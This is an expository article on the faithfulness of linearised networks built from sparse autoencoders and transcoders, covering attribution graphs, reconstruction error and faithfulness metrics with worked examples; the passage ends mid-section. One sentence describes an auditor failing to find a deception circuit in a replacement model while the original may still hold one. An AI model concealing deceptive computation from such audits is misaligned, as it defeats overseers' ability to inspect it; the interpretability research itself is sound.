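# Faithfulness of linearised networks built from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

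## What is replaced, what becomes linear, and three senses of faithful

A linearised network stands in for a trained neural network, and its internal parts affect one another by simple addition. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, use linearised networks to trace how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. They replace some of the original network's components with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and hold most of the remaining nonlinearity constant. The result is a graph in which each node is a feature and each arrow has a number for how much one feature adds to another.

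A graph of this kind describes the substitute, and faithfulness concerns whether it also describes the original network. A substitute may be faithful to the network's internal activations, its predictions, or the steps by which it reaches those predictions, and it may reproduce some of these without the others.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that the vector becomes a running total, the residual stream. Two blocks contribute in turn in a standard layer:

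h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the attention block and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll these equations over all layers, so that the stream at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Because the stream is a sum, one can split it into contributions and ask how much each supplies to a later block. All the linear graphs discussed below rely on this property.

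The nonlinear steps are inside the blocks. An MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. In the simplest case σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The effect of two inputs together is then no longer the sum of their separate effects, because one input may raise a neuron above zero only when the other is also present.

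Attention moves information between tokens in two steps. Each attention head first computes a pattern of weights, one for each token it can draw on, by taking dot products of transformed stream vectors and passing them through a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. This step, called the "QK circuit" after the query and key vectors it compares, is nonlinear. The head then applies fixed matrices to the stream vectors and adds up the results using those weights. This second step, called the "OV circuit" for output and value, is linear once the weights are given.

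Finally, the network normalises the stream before passing it to a block, which involves dividing the vector by a measure of its size. This denominator depends on the whole vector, so normalisation is also nonlinear, but with a fixed denominator it only rescales the vector. The usual recipe replaces the MLPs and freezes the attention patterns and the denominators.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

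Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better units. In the notation of Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, slightly simplified, it takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

where f is a list of feature activations, usually far longer than x itself. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation and drives most entries of f to zero, with λ setting the price of activity. Each feature thus has two vectors of its own: an encoder vector (a row of E), whose dot product with the input determines how strongly the feature fires, and a decoder vector (a column of D), the direction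 that it adds to the output. L0, the average number of features active per token, measures how sparse the dictionary is. Later variants enforce sparsity in other ways, for example with a learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) or by keeping only the k largest activations, but the two-matrix design stays.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

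f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df

with training loss ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. An SAE therefore describes a state of the network, while a transcoder describes a step between two states.

That difference decides whether the graph comes out linear. Suppose that one SAE sits before an MLP and another after it, and that a researcher wants to know how a feature z of the first affects a feature z′ of the second. Every path between them runs through the MLP's neurons, and inserting the SAEs has done nothing to those. What remains is to estimate the effect from gradients. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the standard estimate as

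z · (∂z′/∂z) = z · (∂z′/∂y)(∂y/∂z)

with y for the activation of the MLP in between. The trouble is the last factor. It changes with the input, since the rest of the stream helps to determine which neurons are above zero. The estimate is also only an approximation for anything but small changes. A single neuron computing y = ReLU(x − 1) has a derivative of 1 at x = 2, so the formula credits x with 2 units of output, though removing x altogether lowers the output by only 1.

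Dunefsky and colleagues use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate what is lost. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature helps activate a later feature, after the MLP. But the researcher can't tell from that experiment whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays inactive in some sentences where the Polish feature fires.

A transcoder spans the MLP instead of standing on either side of it. The contribution of feature i in one transcoder to feature j in a later one, at the same token and by the direct route through the residual stream, is

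zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature, dᵢ its decoder vector and eⱼ the encoder vector of the later feature. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a constant that one can read off the weights.

A transcoder also contains a ReLU, and Ge and colleagues explain why this nonlinearity is acceptable when the MLP's is not. Sparse training gives the transcoder hidden units that a person can interpret, so these units can serve as the nodes of the graph, and the ReLU then sits inside a node rather than on the path between two nodes. In principle, one could draw the same sort of graph with the MLP's own neurons as nodes, and no approximation would be necessary. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the report from the AI company Anthropic that set the pattern for most later work, mentions raw neurons as a usable alternative. A transcoder's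 nodes are easier to interpret, but they belong to an approximation of the MLP.

Studies disagree about how much more error a transcoder introduces than an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs at equal sparsity, though they acknowledge having tuned the learning rate on transcoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with Gemma Scope, a public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which transcoders did worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in all six layers compared. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict, but it would still be wrong to assume that a transcoder adds no extra error.

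Transcoders come in two layouts. Features in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) write only to the MLP output of their own layer. Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the design that Ameisen and colleagues use, read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of layers 1 to ℓ. Writing across layers shortens the graphs, and it also creates connections in the substitute network that the original does not have.

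### Building the linear graph

The first step is to replace the output of every MLP in the network with the transcoders' reconstruction. Attention and normalisation work as before. The result is the full replacement model, which runs on any prompt. It is also the harshest test of the transcoders, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one. The transcoders were trained only on activations from the original network, but here they receive activations altered by their own errors.

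A local replacement model matches the original model more closely, but only for one prompt. To build it, researchers run the original on that prompt and record the reconstruction error ε = y − ŷ at each layer and token, where y is the MLP's true output and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation. They then add ε back as a constant, so every activation matches the original's. In the graph, ε becomes an error node with arrows leading to later features but none leading in, so the graph doesn't explain its value.

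Researchers treat these nodes differently. Ge and colleagues call them "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and detach them all before searching for a circuit, though they note that the errors help the model perform. Ameisen and colleagues keep them, so the total remains correct but is partly unexplained.

The next step freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. The path from one feature to another then consists only of fixed linear operations. The residual stream carries a vector unchanged, a head multiplies it by constant matrices and a constant attention weight, and normalisation divides it by a constant.

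The edges follow directly. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and through attention heads. A feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to its target contributes 1.5. Apart from constant bias terms, the incoming edges of a feature sum exactly to its pre-activation, the number that goes into its ReLU.

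Ge and colleagues traced one such sum in GPT-2 small, for a feature that is active inside square brackets, on strings like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the tokens "1" and "2", an opening-bracket feature from an earlier layer supplied 104.1% and 102.6% of the feature's activation. At "3", where an inner bracket has just closed, the share was 314.2%. Shares can exceed 100% because other edges are negative, in this case those from a closing-bracket feature. On average, 83.8% of the positive contribution came through one attention head.

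The linearity holds only up to each feature's activation threshold. Edges add up to a feature's pre-activation, and the feature's activation equals that sum if it lies above the threshold and is zero otherwise. The direct effect of one active feature on another is linear, but an effect that passes through a third feature may not be, because the third feature may switch off. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula presupposes that the target is already active, so a large edge does not establish that the source makes the target fire. They add that no bound on the transcoder's error carries over to the edge values. A standard graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity matters, as when one feature suppresses another that would have changed the answer.

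Freezing attention patterns and normalisation denominators has its own drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, which are correct but not very informative. Because the graph treats the attention pattern as a constant, it leaves out the more interesting computation, which is how attention came to settle on that earlier token (a word that followed "Aunt" before is a good guess for what follows "Aunt" now). Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that a model with stored normalisation denominators gives the wrong response to an intervention that would have changed those denominators substantially in the original network.

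### The construction on a single neuron

One neuron is enough to see what the error term does and does not repair. Let the original component be

y = ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose that training has produced a one-feature transcoder that is close but not right:

ŷ = 0.9 · ReLU(x − 0.8)

The transcoder's threshold is a little too low and its slope a little too flat. On the prompt under study, x = 2, so the original outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The error is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, and adding this constant to the transcoder's output gives a corrected model that is exact at x = 2. The linear graph also treats the feature as active for every x, which turns the corrected model into the straight line 0.9(x − 0.8) − 0.08, or 0.9x − 0.80.

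| Input x | Original | Transcoder alone | Transcoder plus error | Linear graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the prompt) | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.80 |

At x = 3, the corrected model's output is 0.10 too low because its slope is 0.9 and the true slope is 1. At x = 0, the original and the transcoder both output 0, but the constant error term remains, so the corrected model outputs −0.08. The linear graph, extended below the threshold at x = 0.8, gives −0.80, which is ten times as far from the true output.

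The third column shows that, away from the prompt, the uncorrected transcoder does better than the corrected one, with 1.98 against 1.90 at x = 3 and an exact match at x = 0. This will not hold for every transcoder, but it shows that a correction made for one input need not improve the match at others.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a chosen point and departs from it further away. The comparison slightly overstates how well the local replacement model matches the original. A first-order Taylor expansion at x = 2 would have the correct value and slope. Adding back the error guarantees only the correct value, and in this example the slope at x = 2 is wrong.

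### Activations, outputs, mechanisms

Any replacement can be judged by how well it reconstructs the activations, usually measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the original activation. The FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the mean. Over the inputs 0, 2 and 3, the transcoder above makes errors of 0, −0.08 and 0.02. The squared errors sum to 0.0068 and the squared deviations of the true outputs from their mean sum to 2, so the FVU is 0.0034, which is excellent by this measure.

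Behavioural faithfulness is how well the replacement preserves the network's output. One measure is the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. KL divergence compares the two models' predicted distributions. It is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), where p is the original's probability and q the replacement's, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first. Some papers report "loss recovered", which places the rise in cross-entropy on a scale between the intact model and one with the component ablated. Shi and colleagues warn that some studies ablate the component by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its mean, so scores on the two scales are not comparable.

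A good reconstruction does not settle the output. Let y be the score from which the network computes the probability of token A, and let the only rival, token B, have a fixed score of 1.04. At x = 2 the original gives A a score of 1.00 and so predicts B. The uncorrected transcoder gives A a score of 1.08 and predicts A. The top token has changed with an FVU of 0.0034. In this case the KL divergence is only 0.0008, because both models regard the choice as nearly even, at 49% and 51% for A. But if a later layer multiplies the gap between the scores by 100, the original puts 98% on B, the replacement puts 98% on A, and the divergence is about 3.9. Reconstruction error does not register what later layers do with a mistake. (If the text really does continue with A, the replacement even has the lower cross-entropy, so a small rise in that measure is no proof of equal predictions either.)

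Real networks show the same mismatch between variance and effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and others in which an ordinary SAE had 593 features near one high-variance direction, although overwriting that direction, except at the first token, barely changed the model's output. A dictionary trained on the output and later activations had 2 features there. Shi and colleagues also report the reverse case, from a study of vectors that represent concepts. The researchers picked out a component of these vectors for its influence on the words the model would go on to produce. This component held a median of 6 to 7% of a vector's variance, but swapping in a second concept's component brought that concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping everything else did so on 5%. A reconstruction could miss a component of that size and still have a low FVU.

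The last and most demanding sense, mechanistic faithfulness, is whether the replacement computes its output by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues propose to measure it by perturbation, making the same change in both models and checking how closely their responses match. The corrected transcoder shows why this test is needed even when the outputs match. At x = 2 its output is exact, its KL divergence from the original is zero and the top token is the same. When x is raised to 3, the original's output rises by 1.00 and the corrected model's by 0.90. When x is lowered to 0, the original's output falls by 1.00, the corrected model's by 1.08 and the linear graph's by 1.80.

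The exact match at x = 2 is no evidence of how good the transcoder is. A transcoder that always outputs zero, with an error term of 1, would match just as exactly without responding to x. A local replacement model matches the original on its own prompt by construction, whether the dictionary is good or useless. Good dictionaries differ from useless ones in how much of the output passes through the features rather than the error nodes.

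Agreement on many prompts, with no correction, is better evidence, but it has the same gap. If the training data had contained only inputs above 1, the line x − 1 would have reproduced every output of the neuron with zero error, but it would have given −1 at x = 0. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, in their own method, a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the original's, and that the difference would appear only on unusual inputs. Braun and others found that dictionaries trained only to preserve the output learned different features from one training run to the next and sent the computation along different routes.

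The gap matters most for negative findings. Barez and colleagues describe an auditor who searches a replacement model for a circuit that produces deception and finds none. The original network may compute the same outputs differently, so it could still contain such a circuit.

The result of a perturbation test depends on what is measured and how large the change is. In the example, every response has the right sign but the wrong size, so the replacement would pass a test of direction alone but fail a test of magnitude. A small step up or down from x = 2 reveals only the error in the slope. The much larger failure of the linear graph appears only once x has dropped below the threshold.

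## The performance GPT-4 loses when one autoencoder is inserted

In the mildest replacement, researchers overwrite the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of it, without adding an error term to correct the difference. The later layers then compute from the reconstruction. The network is still nonlinear, but since nothing else changes, any drop in its performance comes from this substitution.

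In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. The activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, and the SAE kept only the k largest feature activations for each token (a TopK SAE). When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

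### Two scales for the same damage

The 10% figure converts a loss into an amount of compute. A language model's cross-entropy falls along a smooth curve as its developers spend more compute on training. To make the conversion, one measures the cross-entropy with the SAE inserted, finds the point on the curve where an intact model would do equally well, and divides the compute at that point by the compute that went into GPT-4. If the curve has the form L = aC^(−b), with L for cross-entropy and C for compute, then

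C′/C = (L′/L)^(−1/b)

where L′ is the cross-entropy with the SAE inserted and C′ is the matching compute. Some invented numbers, chosen to agree with the published results, show what this does. Let L be 1.50 nats per token (the nat is the unit of cross-entropy under natural logarithms), let L′ be 1.68 and let b be 0.05. The ratio is 1.12^(−20), or about 0.10. A 12% rise in cross-entropy corresponds to a tenfold cut in compute, because cross-entropy improves so slowly as compute grows.

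Earlier papers mostly gave the fraction of loss recovered:

1 − (L′ − L)/(L₀ − L)

Here L₀ is the cross-entropy with the same activations set to zero. In the residual stream this erases everything the network has computed so far, so L₀ is very high. If the ablated model guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens, L₀ would be ln(100,000), about 11.5 nats. The SAE in the example then raises the cross-entropy by 0.18 nats out of a possible 10, for a score of 98.2%. Gao and colleagues report this score for their SAE, but they object to the measure because even a very poor reconstruction does much better than a vector of zeros.

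Newer SAEs can recover almost the same share of the loss and still differ in their features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million tokens recovered 99.7%. Both had well over a thousand active features per token, which makes a high score easy to reach. But the rate of absorption, a fault in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover, was about 10% in the SAE trained on less data and 21% in the one trained on more.

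The compute scale is more informative because it compares the model with the autoencoder inserted to a working one, but it does not imply that GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of its abilities. The figure comes from contexts of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues concede may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also lacked the compute to train their largest SAE to convergence, so longer training might have reduced the loss in performance.

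### From squared error to KL divergence

Ordinary SAE training minimises squared error, so it matters whether a smaller squared error also brings the predictions closer to the original's. Gao and colleagues found a regular relation. When they fixed the number of active features and varied only the size of the dictionary, KL divergence followed a power law in the mean squared error (MSE):

KL ≈ c · MSE^p

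On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope p. The rise in cross-entropy followed a power law too.

This kind of relation is natural when errors are small. KL divergence can't go below zero, so near a perfect match it grows with the square of the error, as MSE does. If a larger dictionary shrank the error without changing its direction, KL would be proportional to MSE and p would be 1. The factor c, however, depends on the error's direction and on how later layers transform it.

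The law therefore does not work for comparing different kinds of insertion. At equal MSE, TopK SAEs harmed GPT-2 small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did. When Gao and colleagues raised k well above its training value, MSE became much worse, but the harm to predictions was smaller than the increase in MSE would suggest. Relative squared error is also lower near the end of GPT-2 small than at earlier layers, even though the harm to predictions is greater.

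At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual stream is more than ten times as large as that of other tokens. The SAE reconstructs it with an unusually low relative error, but replacing it with the reconstruction does more damage than doing the same for other tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that later tokens rely on this large vector as a default target for their attention, so a small relative error there can disrupt how the model processes the rest of the text.

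A bigger dictionary may not remove the error either. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs includes a term that depends on k but not on the number of features:

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32, the irreducible error in the fit is about 0.20. If the fit holds for larger dictionaries, about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however many features the SAE had. The researchers suspect that some of the activation is unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary captures very inefficiently.

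### Training on the model's predictions

Since squared error misjudges which mistakes matter, one remedy is to train the SAE on the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call the result an end-to-end SAE. They insert the SAE into a model with fixed weights, run the remaining layers and minimise

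KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

where y is now the original output distribution and ŷ the distribution with the SAE inserted. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with φ in place of λ. Nothing in this objective rewards the SAE for reproducing its input.

A variant adds the squared difference between the original and altered activations at all later layers. These are the results for three SAEs with similar sparsity at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

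| Training objective | Active features per token | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| KL divergence | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| KL divergence and later activations | 36.8 | 0.124 |

Across a wider range of sparsity, both new objectives cut the rise to less than 45% of its former size. Neither a larger dictionary nor twice the training data noticeably helped the ordinary SAEs, which suggests that their objective caused the rise.

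The variant is meant to prevent the changes of route mentioned earlier. With KL alone, later activations differed much more from the original model's than with an ordinary SAE. The extra term reduced errors in later layers to about the level of an ordinary SAE, made the features reproducible, and kept most of the gain. But end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

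It is also possible to leave the SAE as it is and adjust the model around it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a fixed weight matrix W:

Wx becomes Wx + ABx

A and B are thin matrices, so their product can change the output in only a few directions. Chen and colleagues trained these corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of training closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. Correcting only the layer just after the SAE gave 88% of the reduction from correcting all later layers.

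Although the adapters improved cross-entropy on average, they made it worse on 37% of tokens. A more basic difficulty for interpretability is that the adapted model is no longer the one researchers set out to explain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the adapters brought activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's, so the gain did not come from making the model process its inputs less like the original.

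Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that most of the training can stay as it was. He trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

½(MSE + α · KL), where α = MSE/KL

Recomputing α for each batch keeps the two terms equal in size. This short fine-tune closed 20 to 50% of the cross-entropy gap. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at 40, 80 and 160 active features per token, but did worse at 20.

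### Why the gains do not add up

Karvonen found that combining the three methods closed hardly any more of the gap, which suggests that they correct many of the same faults. He placed a small trainable layer after an SAE to adjust its reconstruction. On its own, this layer gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Adding it to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further improvement. Combinations with LoRA gave similar results.

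He infers that SAEs trained on squared error share a common error that is easy to correct. The overlap alone is weak evidence for this, because fine-tuning might have reached the limit of what a sparse code can carry, in which case no later adjustment could restore the missing information. A LoRA correction of rank 2, applied to the SAE's own weights, provides better evidence because it captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. It can move the output of each weight matrix in only two directions, so it should have done little if the recoverable loss had come from thousands of unrelated mistakes in separate features. The finding that most of the improvement comes from one adapted layer also supports his inference.

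It is unclear what the common error consists of. Shrinkage, the tendency of the ‖f‖₁ penalty to make all feature activations too small, seems an unlikely explanation. Karvonen ran these comparisons on a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, and Gao and colleagues found no shrinkage in SAEs of that type. Correcting the error still leaves at least half of the gap.

The fine-tune also did not improve the features overall. On SAEBench, which tests how well features isolate known concepts, some scores rose and others fell. SAEs with full end-to-end training did clearly worse on several tests than ordinary ones with similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests that their features may track the model's computation more closely but be harder for people to interpret. The tests can't show whether this is true, because features score higher when they match human concepts.

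### A better predictor and a worse copy

All these methods aim to restore the original model's cross-entropy. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduced it below that level. For each token, the method scores each layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then inserts the SAE's reconstruction at the highest-scoring layer. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, cross-entropy was 0.20 nats lower than the intact model's, so the fraction of loss recovered was 103%. The fraction was 133% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from Alibaba.

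By other measures the reconstruction was poor:

| SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Change in cross-entropy | KL divergence | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one fixed layer | +0.10 | 109 | 0.13 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.24 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 | not given |

The KL figures are so large because the code Zeng and colleagues describe divides the total by the number of sequences, not tokens. With their 512-token sequences, 109 and 495 would be about 0.2 and 1.0 nats per token. This doesn't affect the comparison between rows. When they fine-tuned the decoder to match the original model's predictions, KL fell by four-fifths and the advantage in cross-entropy disappeared.

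There is no contradiction in this. Let r be the true distribution of the next token, p the original model's prediction and q the prediction with the SAE inserted. The expected change in cross-entropy is

KL(r, q) − KL(r, p)

The change in cross-entropy compares how far each prediction lies from the text, and does not directly measure how far the replacement's prediction lies from the original's. Suppose that token A follows 80% of the time, and that the original gives it a probability of 60% and the replacement gives it 80%. The replacement predicts the text better, lowering cross-entropy by 0.09 nats, but it is an unfaithful copy, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.10 nats.

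ScopeSAE uses the next token to choose the layer, but its gain does not seem to depend on seeing the answer. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction as the target instead, cross-entropy fell by almost as much, 0.21 nats. It fell by 0.44 nats where the original model's top prediction was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong, which suggests that the reconstruction mainly makes the model more confident. They regard this as sharpening the prediction rather than corrupting it, but the extra confidence is an error for someone who wants to explain why the original model was unsure.

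KL divergence is thus the safer measure of behavioural faithfulness, and some recent papers, such as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), report it per token alongside the change in cross-entropy. But a low KL divergence is weak evidence about the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values did only modestly worse on both measures than fully trained ones. When training could move the decoder vectors slightly from their random starting points, the SAEs closely matched trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better.

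### Benchmark scores and generated answers

Averages over ordinary text may also miss damage to particular abilities. Chen and colleagues left one SAE in the forward pass of three Gemma 2 models and gave them standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The scores are percentages:

| Model and test | Original | With SAE | With SAE and LoRA |
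|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the smallest model lost about a fifth of its margin over chance. The largest lost less than 3% of its margin on MMLU but about 11% on HellaSwag, so these results don't establish that the insertion harms large models less. LoRA recovered between a quarter and a half of most losses.

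The evidence is less consistent for generated text. Chen and colleagues also scored the models' written answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma-2-9B scored 3 to 5 points lower with the SAE on all three measures. The other two models showed no clear change, given standard errors of about 1.7 points.

*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a much larger failure in a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy dropped only slightly when the SAE replaced activations at the image tokens, but when it replaced them at every token, accuracy fell nearly to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. This is probably because the SAE was trained mainly on image captions with simple instructions, while the test used complex multiple-choice questions. A low average loss on text like the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on other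 prompts.

Performance also falls quickly as more SAEs are inserted. When Chen and colleagues put three SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, cross-entropy was 3.55 nats, and with seven it was 7.83. LoRA reduced these to 2.45 and 2.78, again by changing the model under study.

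## What the reconstruction error contains in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction lowers the model's performance, which shows that the reconstruction error matters, but not why. The SAE may have left out something that later layers use, or the error may act like random noise, doing about as much damage as an error of the same size in any other direction. An error node in a linearised graph could therefore be either an unexplained part of the mechanism or just a disturbance.

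### Errors and random vectors of the same length

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, proposed a test that replaces an activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and, separately, with x + εu. Here ε is the distance between x and x̂, and u is a unit vector in a uniformly random direction. Both replacements are the same distance from x, so if the SAE's errors were random, the two should change the model's predictions about equally.

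In GPT-2 small, KL divergence over 2 million tokens was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the residual-stream reconstruction as with the random vector, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Shrinkage did not explain the gap, because KL divergence was almost zero when Gurnee kept the true activation's direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's. The gap also did not depend on errors adding up across many tokens. When he altered the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still increased KL divergence more than twice as much as a random vector did at that token and, in all but one layer, at the next.

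Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that lowering the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. But when he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, some did about as much damage as the average random vector, while others did far more. The size of this difference did not correlate with how common a token was. It correlated best with the difference for the same token at other layers, so some tokens seem to be hard for SAEs throughout the network.

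A commenter on the post argued that the result could be good news for SAEs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it changes each reading only slightly, and the network may filter out such small changes. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got some activations slightly wrong would concentrate its error in a few of those directions and so do more harm. Gurnee found the argument sensible but replied that, if it were right, every reconstruction should do unusually large damage, and the scattered results did not show this.

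### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Gurnee had also suspected that the random vectors were a poor standard of comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while his random vectors spread evenly over all of them. For small errors, one can write the KL divergence as

KL ≈ ½ eᵀHe

where e is the error and H is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Gurnee's own hypothetical shows what this implies. Suppose that a space has 1,000 dimensions but activations use only 500, and that the model ignores the rest. An evenly spread random vector wastes half of its squared length on dimensions that don't matter, so it causes half the KL divergence of an equally long error within the 500. The error looks twice as harmful as chance although it points nowhere special. On the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would arise if GPT-2 small responded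 to only about 170 of its 768 dimensions.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) therefore used more realistic random directions. The first kind was the difference between two vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The covariance describes how strongly activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The second kind was the difference between two real activations from unrelated text.

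The comparison does not use an earlier baseline that moved from the original activation towards another one. Moving in that direction subtracts part of the original activation, which turned out to be especially damaging and would have made the SAE look good.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used evenly spread vectors as the baseline, but most of it disappeared with either of the realistic baselines. At layer 6, ordinary SAEs at various sparsity levels did nearly the same damage as the random directions. The match was looser at some other layers, and they could not explain why.

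End-to-end SAEs, which train on the model's predictions, behaved differently. Lee and Heimersheim extended each error direction to a range of lengths. For ordinary SAEs, KL divergence rose much as it did along the realistic random directions, but for end-to-end SAEs it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then climbed steeply. For scale, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training should produce this low divergence, since it permits large errors as long as they hardly affect the output.

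Part of that shape may come from the measure, KL divergence. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that KL divergence starts flat and then jumps even when the perturbation comes just before the output, where no later layer can filter it. But the measure can't explain why the two kinds of SAE differ at the same length.

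Under the new baseline, there is no longer evidence that ordinary SAE errors are unusually harmful, though they still do damage. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some added and some subtracted. An error that does as much damage as such a difference might contain features the SAE missed, or it might be noise with the same covariance as real activations. The test can't distinguish these cases because it compares only the amount of damage.

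### Linear and nonlinear error

To find out what the error consists of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided it into two parts. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the error e from the original activation x:

linear error = Bx + c

nonlinear error = e − (Bx + c)

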